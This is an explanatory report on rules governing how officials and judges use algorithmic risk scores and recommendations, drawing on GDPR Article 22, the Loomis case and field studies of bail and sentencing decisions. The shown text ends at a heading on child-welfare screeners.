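# Rules for how officials use algorithmic recommendations: from requiring a human in the loop to prescribing the decision process

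## How a person and an algorithm can share a decision

Public authorities in many countries use software to help officials decide who receives a benefit, who waits in jail before trial, or which visa application needs a closer look. The software's algorithmic recommendation may be a score, a label, a ranking or a proposed outcome. An official then makes the decision, or at least signs it. Lawmakers have long relied on that official as a safeguard against errors and bias in the software, so many laws contain a human-in-the-loop mandate, which requires a person to take part in a decision or approve it but specifies little or nothing about how. Some lawmakers have since adopted process rules, which prescribe steps in using a recommendation, such as when the official sees it, what else the official must consider and what goes into the record.

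The difference matters because a mandate works only if the person can do the job it assigns. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that their drafters assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively while rarely citing evidence that they could. The work of oversight depends on how the software produces its output.

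### From data to a recommendation

Most of these tools make a prediction. An agency has some facts about a person and wants to know something it cannot observe, such as whether a claim is improper or whether a defendant will miss a court date. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan describe the usual method. A formula first condenses the facts into one number, the risk score. Ideally the score equals the probability of the outcome among people with the same recorded facts:

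r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

Here X stands for the facts and Y for the outcome, where Y = 1 means that the claim is improper or the defendant fails to appear. The tool then turns the number into a label by flagging a case if r(x) is greater than a threshold t.

Setting the threshold t is a policy choice, because it depends on how harmful a wrong flag is compared with a missed case, and the data do not determine that. If the two are equally harmful, a threshold of one half produces the fewest errors on average. If a wrong flag is worse, the threshold should be higher, and the tool will then miss more of the cases it is meant to find. Whoever sets the threshold usually makes this choice long before any caseworker opens a file.

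A score can be simple enough to work out on paper, without machine learning. One example is the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for US courts deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Under the rules in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a prior felony conviction adds one point to the score for the risk of a new arrest, two or more recent failures to appear in court add two, and an earlier sentence to incarceration adds two. The total converts to a scale from 1 to 6. A separate count for violent offences triggers a "violence flag" at four points, so a single point can determine whether a defendant is flagged.

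The tool's score does not itself propose release or detention, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research. Local officials write a matrix that links scores to conditions of release, and the judge makes the final decision. A judge may disagree with the resulting recommendation because of the points the tool assigns, because of the matrix, or because the judge knows something about the defendant that the tool does not count.

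### Where a person enters

People can enter this chain before the output, after it, or only when someone complains.

People design the tool, choose the threshold and enter the data before the algorithm produces its output. They can also form a view of the case before then. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes an AI-first workflow, in which the person sees the recommendation and then accepts or rejects it, from a human-first workflow, in which the person makes a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. A judgment-first procedure is a human-first workflow in which the person also records the provisional decision, so that a later reader can see whether the recommendation changed it.

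After the output, a great deal depends on what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required sign-off a "gate" and a power of veto a "switch". Behind a gate, no decision issues until the official acts. With a switch, the decision takes effect unless the official steps in. An overloaded office will therefore fail in different ways under the two designs: unread files pile up behind a gate, and pass straight through where the official has only a veto. (A gate has its own weakness, since a tired official can clear the pile by approving everything.)

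Human review on appeal happens after the decision, and only for people who know they can complain and manage to do so. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits and whose staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO treats that arrangement as lacking meaningful human involvement. In its view, a person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still be changed, and merely building the system or entering the data does not count. This guidance is a draft from March 2026. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in November.

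### Solely automated and assisted decisions

The bank's credit limits are solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person in which no human has a meaningful part. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK successor are based on this legal category. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978. In an assisted decision, software gives information to a person, who makes the decision. For example, the ICO describes a human resources manager who receives an automatic alert about an employee's lateness, reviews the attendance data and then issues a warning.

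Assisted decisions are the norm in government, at least in European migration and asylum, the field Palmiotto (2024) studied in *When Is a Decision Automated?*. They vary widely. One British tool sorted applications to stay in the UK after Brexit by complexity and assigned them to caseworkers with suitable experience. Another sorts couples who plan to marry into green and red groups, to detect sham marriages. An official makes the final decision under both tools, but a red label could bring interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days before that decision.

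One procedure can also contain both types of decision. ETIAS is the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa. As Palmiotto describes its design, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks return no hit, and a national office handles the application manually if they do, so a person is involved in every refusal but not necessarily in an approval. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale point out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) that some people may get only the automated part of such a process, even if it looks adequately staffed overall, and that an early automated step can rule out outcomes that a later official could otherwise have chosen.

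Whether a decision is assisted or automated also depends on how the official behaves. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that an assisted decision becomes automated in effect when an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Merely requiring a human in the loop does little to prevent this token review, or rubber-stamping. Lawyers use the standard of meaningful human involvement to distinguish real influence from token approval, but an agency must still work out what its caseworkers should do with a list of flagged files.

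### One tool and three reviewers

In an invented example, a benefits agency receives 1,000 claims, of which 100 are improper and 900 proper. Its algorithm flags 80 of the improper claims and 90 of the proper ones. The agency automatically pays the 830 unflagged claims and sends the 170 flagged ones to a caseworker, who must approve or overturn each flag. The agency refuses a claim if the caseworker approves its flag.

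The tool wrongly flags only 10% of proper claims, but 90 of its 170 flags (53%) are wrong because proper claims outnumber improper ones by nine to one. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the tool's value. The tool labels 890 claims correctly, while an agency that paid every claim without review would be right about 900. Whether the tool is worth using depends on how the agency weighs a wrong refusal against a wrong payment, and on what happens to the flagged claims.

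Reviewer A accepts all of the algorithm's flags. Reviewer B overturns 20% of them at random, perhaps to appear attentive. Reviewer C reads each file and overturns 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones.

| Reviewer | Flags overturned | Proper claims refused | Improper claims released | Share of refusals that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: accepts every flag | 0 | 90 | 0 | 53% |
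| B: overturns 20% at random | 34 | 72 | 16 | 53% |
| C: reads each file | 62 | 36 | 8 | 33% |

All three reviewers satisfy a rule that a person must approve every refusal. Reviewer B refuses fewer proper claims than Reviewer A, but only because B refuses fewer claims of every kind, so a claimant refused by B is as likely to have been wrongly refused as one refused by A. Only Reviewer C's refusals are more reliable than the tool's flags.

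A count of overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the recommendation, would not reveal this. Suppose a fourth reviewer overturned 62 flags at random, as many as Reviewer C. About 57 proper claims would stay refused and about 29 improper ones would go through, compared with 36 and 8 for Reviewer C, who reads the files. No reviewer can catch the 20 improper claims that the tool missed, because reviewers never see those files.

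The EDPS would probably object to the tool itself. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), it advises agencies not to deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Reviewer C has to overturn more than a third of the flags and still wrongly refuses 36 people.

### How people misjudge recommendations

Reviewer A may have too many files. But people also misjudge recommendations in several known ways even when they have time to read.

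Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its accuracy deserves. A caseworker with this bias might see that the income records look fine but refuse the claim anyway, assuming the tool has found a problem. Experiments since 2019 have tested how often people catch an algorithm's errors.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an automated output less weight than its accuracy justifies. A caseworker with this tendency would release many of the 80 improper claims along with the proper ones.

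Anchoring is the pull of a first number or suggestion on a later judgment. A caseworker who sees a risk score of 9 out of 10 before opening the file may lower that score and still settle on a higher one than the file alone would justify.

Selective adherence means following a recommendation when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes and discounting it when it does not. It may not show up in totals. Suppose 45 of the 90 wrongly flagged claimants belong to a group the caseworker trusts and 45 to a group the caseworker distrusts. If the caseworker clears 40 of the trusted claimants and 14 of the distrusted ones, 36 proper claims stay refused, the same number as under Reviewer C, but 31 of them are from the distrusted group.

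Automation bias and algorithm aversion call for different remedies. A warning against trusting the tool too much might help a caseworker who over-relies on it but deepen the distrust of one who is already averse to it.

### What a process rule can govern

The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, names four conditions for effective oversight. The operator needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the output, real authority to override it, and "fitting intentions", which means wanting to prevent harm. A rule can supply the first three more easily than the fourth. The EDPS checklist, a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, breaks oversight into smaller items. Together with other proposals, it suggests seven points that a process rule can govern.

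- Who reviews. A rule can require knowledge of the field and training on the tool's known failures. For decisions with serious effects, the EDPS suggests that more than one person check the case independently.
- What the reviewer sees, and when. The screen may show a bare label, or a confidence score and a plain-language account of the reasoning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a range in place of a single number among its remedies, along with an independent judgment before the recommendation appears.
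- What the reviewer must consider. This may include the original file, the claimant's own account and facts that the tool leaves out. It takes time, so a rule may also have to cap the number of cases per shift.
- The power to depart. The EDPS suggests writing the possibility of an override into the job description. Formal authority can be hollow: in Poland, where advisers could change an algorithm's classification of job seekers, the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited it.
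- Reasons. A rule can demand them for overrides only, or for agreement as well. If only overrides need a written reason, agreeing is less work, and a busy official will notice.
- The record. The ICO advises organisations to record how the person took part. A fuller record would hold the recommendation, any provisional decision, the final one and the time between them.
- Later checks. Auditors can re-examine a sample of decisions, plant false outputs to see whether anyone notices, or test how officials decide without the tool.

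An audit's findings depend on which decisions it samples. An auditor who studied only overrides would have nothing to examine in Reviewer A's log. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool, and the EDPS mentions 10% as a possible sampling rate. A 10% sample of Reviewer A's refusals would contain 17 files, of which nine would be wrong on average. To find improper claims that the tool missed, the auditor would have to open payments that no official had reviewed. A 10% sample of those would contain 83 files, including about two improper claims.

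## 1978 to 2018: laws that required a person to take part

### The French rule

The legal category of the solely automated decision comes from French law no. 78-17 of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and civil liberties, which Parliament adopted in December 1977. The same law created France's data protection authority, the CNIL, according to the CNIL's first annual report (1980).

The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), is stricter with judges than with officials. Article 2 bars courts from basing any decision that involves an appraisal of human conduct on an automated profile of the person. An administrative or private decision of the same kind may not have such a profile as its only basis ("pour seul fondement"). On its face, the law barred a judge from basing a sentence on a computer's profile of the defendant, even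 if there were other grounds for the sentence. A tax inspector or a bank could use a profile as long as the decision had some other ground.

Article 2 concerned the grounds of a decision. It did not mention a human reviewer, though a person was the most likely source of a second ground. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them, whether or not an official had also looked at the case.

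Forty years later, French legislators still treated court decisions and administrative decisions differently. During the 2018 revision of the law, the bill's rapporteur, Forteza, proposed in *Amendement No CL104* (2018) to keep the absolute rule for court decisions, and the committee agreed. Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale listed individual administrative decisions among the exceptions to the rule against full automation, provided the software used no sensitive data.

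### The 1995 directive

Fewer than a handful of countries, among them Spain and Portugal, had copied the French rule before 1995, according to *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000). The rule spread through the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. The French government later said, in a bill before the Assemblée nationale, that France had largely inspired the directive.

Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that had legal effects for them or significantly affected them if it was "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The directive did not keep the separate rule for courts.

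Bygrave compared the right to a "house of cards" because all of it fell if any one condition failed. A cash machine that refuses a withdrawal because the account is empty does not evaluate anyone's character, so Article 15 did not apply to it. It did apply to a bank's software that refused credit after analysing a customer's payment history. Bygrave was less certain about software that decides on a pension from a person's income and assets, though he saw solid grounds for including it. Article 15 also made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by a law that protected the person's interests.

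Countries could choose how to implement the right. Norway left it to individuals to object, while Belgium prohibited the decisions outright. In Bygrave's reading, an organisation that received an objection had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them.

### What lawmakers expected of the person

The European Commission, which drafted the directive, explained its reasons in 1990 and 1992. Bygrave quotes both explanations, in which the Commission gives the human decision-maker several different roles.

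One role of the official was to listen to the person affected. The Commission feared in 1990 that institutions would decide on the basis of a person's "data shadow" and leave that person no way to influence the outcome. An official can hear a claimant's account, including facts that no database holds. The final directive accordingly mentioned safeguards such as arrangements that let people put their point of view. Bygrave took this to mean that someone responsible for the decision must hear them before it is final.

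Another reason to require a person was to catch mistakes in individual cases. In 1992 the Commission accepted that a bank could approve loans on an automatic score alone. But if the score was negative, the bank should protect the applicant, for example by waiting for a "flesh and blood" study of the case. ETIAS, the EU travel authorisation system, also allows automatic approvals but not automatic refusals.

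Dignity was a separate concern. Bygrave argued that being judged by a machine could itself be a significant effect, at least where a person had no reason to expect it, because of the insult to that person's integrity. This concern does not depend on accuracy, so involving an official could address it even if the official made more mistakes than the software.

Finally, someone had to answer for the decision. In 1992, three years before the directive became law, the Commission warned that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This describes automation bias. It is an odd argument for the rule the Commission was drafting, because an official who defers too readily to a computer is already taking part in the decision. Article 15 could cover that official only if the decision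 still counted as based "solely" on automated processing.

### How a reviewer takes a decision outside the rule

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 to replace the directive, and it has applied since May 2018. Article 22, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Unlike Article 15 of the directive, it does not require an evaluation of personal aspects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but the UK has replaced it with Articles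 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes.

Because of the word "solely", these protections apply in full or not at all. In the invented benefits agency, software flagged 170 claims. If the software also refused them, the agency would in practice need a law that authorised such refusals and protected the claimants. If a caseworker refused them instead, Article 22 would not apply, so the agency would not need such a law and the claimants could not demand a human review under that article. Adding a reviewer may be much easier than obtaining a new law.

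Using a caseworker so that Article 22 does not apply can be a proper choice. A caseworker who studies each claim provides in advance much of what the article would otherwise let a claimant ask for afterwards. But the agency gets the same legal benefit from a caseworker who signs without reading, unless a decision can count as "solely" automated even when a person takes part.

Bygrave had already argued against reading "solely" too strictly. People write the programs, so no decision is wholly automatic, and on a strict reading the rule would never apply. He proposed asking whether anyone had actively exercised real influence on the outcome. A decision that an official had formally made could still be solely automated if nobody had first assessed the computer's result. The Commission took a similar view in 1992, when it said that data processing could aid a decision but that "human judgement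 must have its place".

### The 2017–2018 guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party, the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, turned this reading into advice for organisations shortly before the GDPR applied. It issued its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* in 2017 and revised them in February 2018. The guidelines treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so it protects people without their having to object.

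It also addressed the sham reviewer directly. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", which brings in three requirements:

- The reviewer needs authority to change the decision, so a clerk who may only pass the result on does not count.
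- The reviewer needs the competence to change it.
- The reviewer should consider all the relevant data as part of the analysis.

The third requirement comes closest to a process rule, because it concerns what the reviewer does with a file. Reviewer A, who accepts every flag in the benefits agency, would fail it, and A's refusals would still count as solely automated. Reviewer B's random overrides affect the results, but B would also fail because B considers nothing. Reviewer C reads each file and would probably pass, even though a third of C's refusals are wrong. The guidelines test whether a person took part in earnest rather than whether the person catches errors.

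They also leave most of the procedure unspecified. The Working Party did not say how long a review should take, whether the reviewer should see the file before the score, or what reasons to write down. It told organisations to record the degree of human involvement, and when it occurs in the process, in their data protection impact assessment. Such an assessment describes how a system is supposed to work, so it would not show whether a particular caseworker had stopped reading the files.

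The incentive to add a reviewer also remained. The Working Party itself suggested that organisations with no exception to rely on consider "significantly increasing the level of human intervention" until the process is no longer fully automated. Whether this works depends on how much involvement is enough, a question that courts and regulators took up later, notably in the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling of 2023.

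### State v. Loomis

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court set an early rule for the decision process, governing what a judge could do with a risk score. No one doubted that a human judge had made the decision.

Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. The trial judge received a presentence report that included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending from criminal records and an interview. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales, which cover pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

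The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor cited them as factors in the sentence anyway. The judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

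Loomis argued that the use of the score denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, for three reasons: he could not test its accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, kept the method secret; it described groups and not him as an individual; and it took account of his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It said Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that appeared in the report, and could argue that other facts showed the score to be wrong. However, checking the answers would not tell him how much weight each one carried. The court also said that a judge who weighed the score with other evidence was still sentencing an individual. It found that including sex made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

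But the court limited how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They can help a judge decide whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, what conditions of supervision to set, and whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, though the score cannot be the deciding factor in that last decision. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

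Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits, together with five cautions:

- Northpointe has treated the tool as proprietary, which prevents disclosure of how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
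- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and its accuracy needs constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed the tool for corrections staff deciding on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court wanted the list of cautions updated as evidence came in. Guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department, which the court quotes, illustrates the second caution. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even if that person has never committed a violent offence. The department predicted that its staff would disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the court expected judges to use similar discretion.

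The limits are hard to apply when a defendant will get either probation or prison. A judge may use the score to help decide whether he can live safely in the community, but not to determine whether he goes to prison, and in such a case the two questions are nearly the same. Loomis's judge had mentioned the score while ruling out probation.

The Supreme Court still upheld his sentence. At a hearing after sentencing, the judge had said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. His statement is weak evidence that he decided independently of the score, because he made it after he had seen the score, passed sentence and heard the challenge, and nobody had recorded what he thought beforehand. A judgment-first procedure would have created that record. The court required reasons that could support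 the sentence without the score, but it did not require judges to form those reasons without the score's influence.

### Warnings or a ban

In 1978, French judges were under a ban close to the one Loomis wanted. The Wisconsin court rejected such a ban mainly because it distrusted decisions made without scores. It wrote that judges and corrections officers had often relied on intuition or habit to decide on treatment and supervision, and that sentencing courts needed more complete information. It thought that a score, used "along with other supporting factors", could help a judge tailor the sentence to the individual. It also expected tools and research to improve, which would make a permanent ban look premature. Some states had gone further than permitting scores. Kentucky, for instance, required judges to consider the results of risk assessments.

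The warnings may not make judges more careful. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), called them an ineffective remedy, partly because they do not tell a judge how far to discount a score. The caution about minority offenders mentions "questions" but names no study, although an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica had found that the tool falsely labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. A judge who reads only the caution could reasonably ignore the score or barely adjust it.

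The comment also expressed doubt that judges could evaluate such a tool at all. The Supreme Court's experience supports this. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief, although she wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

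The comment also warned of anchoring: a judge may know all five cautions and still start from the risk score. It based this prediction on general research about how people use numbers and expert assessments, not on observations of Wisconsin judges. By then, researchers had begun to study what happened to sentences when judges received risk scores. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a comment in a University of North Carolina law journal, describes the cautions as mere "warning labels" and argues that the court misapplied precedent.

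The criticism applies less to the duty to give independent reasons, which requires the judge to do something and leaves a text that an appeal court can read. Abrahamson wanted to strengthen that duty by having judges discuss on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular defendant. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that a judge may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. An appeal court would have to use the judge's own account to tell which had happened. The Harvard comment preferred to keep some scores out of the courtroom, by excluding tools with secret methods or by restricting their use until more studies were available.

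## 2011 onwards: what judges and caseworkers did with risk scores

The Kentucky law that the Wisconsin court mentioned in *Loomis* was five years old by then, and it gave researchers an early chance to see what judges do with risk scores in ordinary cases. Most of the field studies that followed are observational. Researchers compared decisions before and after a change in the law, on either side of a cut-off, or between judges who happened to draw similar cases. In a later randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers did control who saw a recommendation.

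### Kentucky's advice to bail judges

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. The version in use from March 2011 was a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about the defendant's record. The points added up to between 0 and 24, where 5 or less meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer telephoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but did not pass on the points behind it. The judge then decided, within minutes, whether the defendant had to post money to get out.

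House Bill 463, which took effect in June 2011, required the officer to report the risk level on this call and recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who disagreed had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough.

Judges who followed the recommendation would have waived money bail much more often than they had been. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, while judges had been waiving money bail in only 32%. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at a score of 4 instead of 14.

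Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million Kentucky cases. Judges changed the bail they set considerably, but the share of defendants who left jail before trial rose only slightly. These can differ because a judge can waive money bail for someone who would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also increased. The Intercept (2020), drawing on her study, reported that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

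Her study measures the combined effect of all the law's changes to bail decisions. Albright wanted to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level, which many judges had already been hearing. Her data cover about 131,000 initial bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013, and exclude offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests.

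The simplest comparison uses high-risk cases as the control group because the law included no recommendation for them. Relative to that group, the rate at which judges waived money bail in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points from a starting rate of 31%, an increase of about half. But some of this rise could have come from judges who had not previously asked for the risk level.

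To deal with that problem, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Before the law, when the two groups had different labels but neither came with a recommendation, the gap was 6.5 points. The difference, 6.2 points, is her first estimate of the recommendation's effect. She then estimated how often judges had consulted the risk levels before the law, using the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Correcting for this puts the recommendation's own effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants just above the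 line, so this is a 30–40% increase in leniency.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover. In her model, a judge requires money bail when

P(misconduct) × cost of being blamed for it > P(detention) × cost of detaining

A recommendation to be lenient doesn't change the probabilities, but it reduces the blame a judge would face if the defendant commits a crime, because the judge can point to the legislature's advice. This account fits well with the rise in waivers among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could hardly have learned anything new from the label "low risk" in these cases, yet waivers rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

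Her data do not show what the judges were thinking, however. Another possible explanation is that they read the law as an instruction about how lenient to be. Judges also had to give a reason for departing from the advice but not for following it, so her comparison measures the combined effect of the recommendation and this small duty. Her data end in June 2013, before most of the period in which Stevenson saw judges drift back. Kentucky replaced the checklist the next month, which makes it harder to tell how much of the later drift was a return to habit.

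Judges can respond strongly to a recommendation and still override it often. If the waiver rate rose from 31% to about 46% in cases where the law always recommended a waiver, judges still departed from the recommendation about half the time.

Sources disagree about whether the law made bail more unequal. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Kentucky tool widened racial disparities in release. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends between regions. Both findings can be true, because if judges in mostly white rural counties follow lenient advice more readily than city judges do, the statewide gap grows even when no individual judge treats Black and white defendants differently.

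Albright cites two other studies with similar results. David Hausman's work on US immigration detention found that release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool, although the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Bushway, Owens and Piehl used arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guideline worksheets and found that sentences moved with the recommended range even when it was miscalculated.

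### Virginia: a prediction that judges had reasons to ignore

Bail judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will come back to court and stay out of trouble, while sentencing judges must consider several questions, including how much punishment the offender deserves. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent offences such as theft, fraud and drug crimes. Low scorers who would otherwise have gone to jail or prison received a recommendation for an alternative such as probation. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

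In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reviewed the use of risk scores in Virginia and Kentucky. They found little or no effect on incarceration, and wide differences in how individual judges used the scores. Reformers had hoped the scores would standardise decisions and reserve jail for the riskiest people.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, found that judges responded to risk scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But it found no robust evidence that these changes reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. One reason was how judges treated young offenders. Youth raises the score because young people reoffend more often, but judges continued their long-standing practice of being lenient with young offenders, whom they consider less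 to blame.

A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence may agree with the tool's prediction but think that it should not settle the matter. A researcher who judged these decisions only by reoffending would count many of them as errors. Virginia law never specified whether predicted risk should outweigh considerations such as youth, so an override is much harder to grade in sentencing than in a bail hearing.

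Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges, probation officers and other officials in Pennsylvania for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool. She attributed this mainly to local customs about presentence reports, changes that had weakened the tool after years of opposition, and poor distribution of the results to judges. Distrust of computers mattered less. A broader review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that the effect of such tools on pretrial and sentencing decisions is "modest or nonexistent". Albright's result is a partial exception, but it concerns a recommended outcome written into a statute, not a score alone.

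### When bail judges overrode the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tried to find out whether judges were right to depart from the advice, which the evidence above does not show. They used 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and some form of release for everyone else. The report also contained facts the tool did not use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address and any warnings from the pretrial officer. The law allowed judges to consider only information relevant to the risk of misconduct, but they could override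 the tool for any reason. They did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release, 54% of those where it recommended detention, and 18% of cases overall.

Comparing these decisions with the algorithm's is difficult for two reasons. A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, which may reflect leniency and not poor judgment. So the authors compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

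Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at that judge's release rate

A judge who released 80% of defendants is compared with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A positive Δ means the judge's choice of whom to release was worse than the tool's.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if they had been free. The court's shift system helped because it assigned defendants to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their cases show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge released the entire group, the researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

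By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% did worse than a rule that released people at random.

The estimates are not equally firm. The 90% figure has a standard error of 6 points and hardly changed with a different method or when only violent arrests were counted. The abstract of the 2025 journal version gives the same figure. The standard error for the comparison with random release is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be under half. Releasing every defendant would have produced an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people whom judges actually released. That gap would mean that judges detained people who posed less risk than those they released, but it is only slightly larger than the standard error of the estimate.

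The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants whose recorded facts looked alike. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference. Only a background in police work did, and former officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Judges' performance was fairly stable over time, so luck does not explain the differences.

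The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted much. They gave too little weight to the pretrial officer's warnings and to charges of violence against adults, which did predict misconduct. At the same risk score, they set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain other defendants with low scores. In a survey, the weaker judges ranked demographic factors such as race as more important, while the better ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

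These explanations are more tentative than the main result. The data were too noisy to show with confidence which judges matched or beat the algorithm, so the "better" group includes every judge with at least a one-in-ten chance of having done so. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

The setting may also have been a poor one for human judgment. Judges usually decided from the report before the hearing. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link and the prosecutor almost never present, so judges had little chance to hear what the file left out. The study is therefore better evidence about overriding a tool after a two-minute reading of the same paperwork than about overriding it after a full hearing. It also cannot show how well the judges would have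 done without the tool, because all of them had it.

Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight will suit everyone. Most judges in their sample would have made more accurate decisions by following the recommendation, but requiring every judge to follow it would also have prevented the city's best decisions. They suggest teaching judges which additional facts are worth considering. That would be a process rule about what the reviewer must consider, which their study did not test.

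### Child-welfare screeners who caught wrong scores

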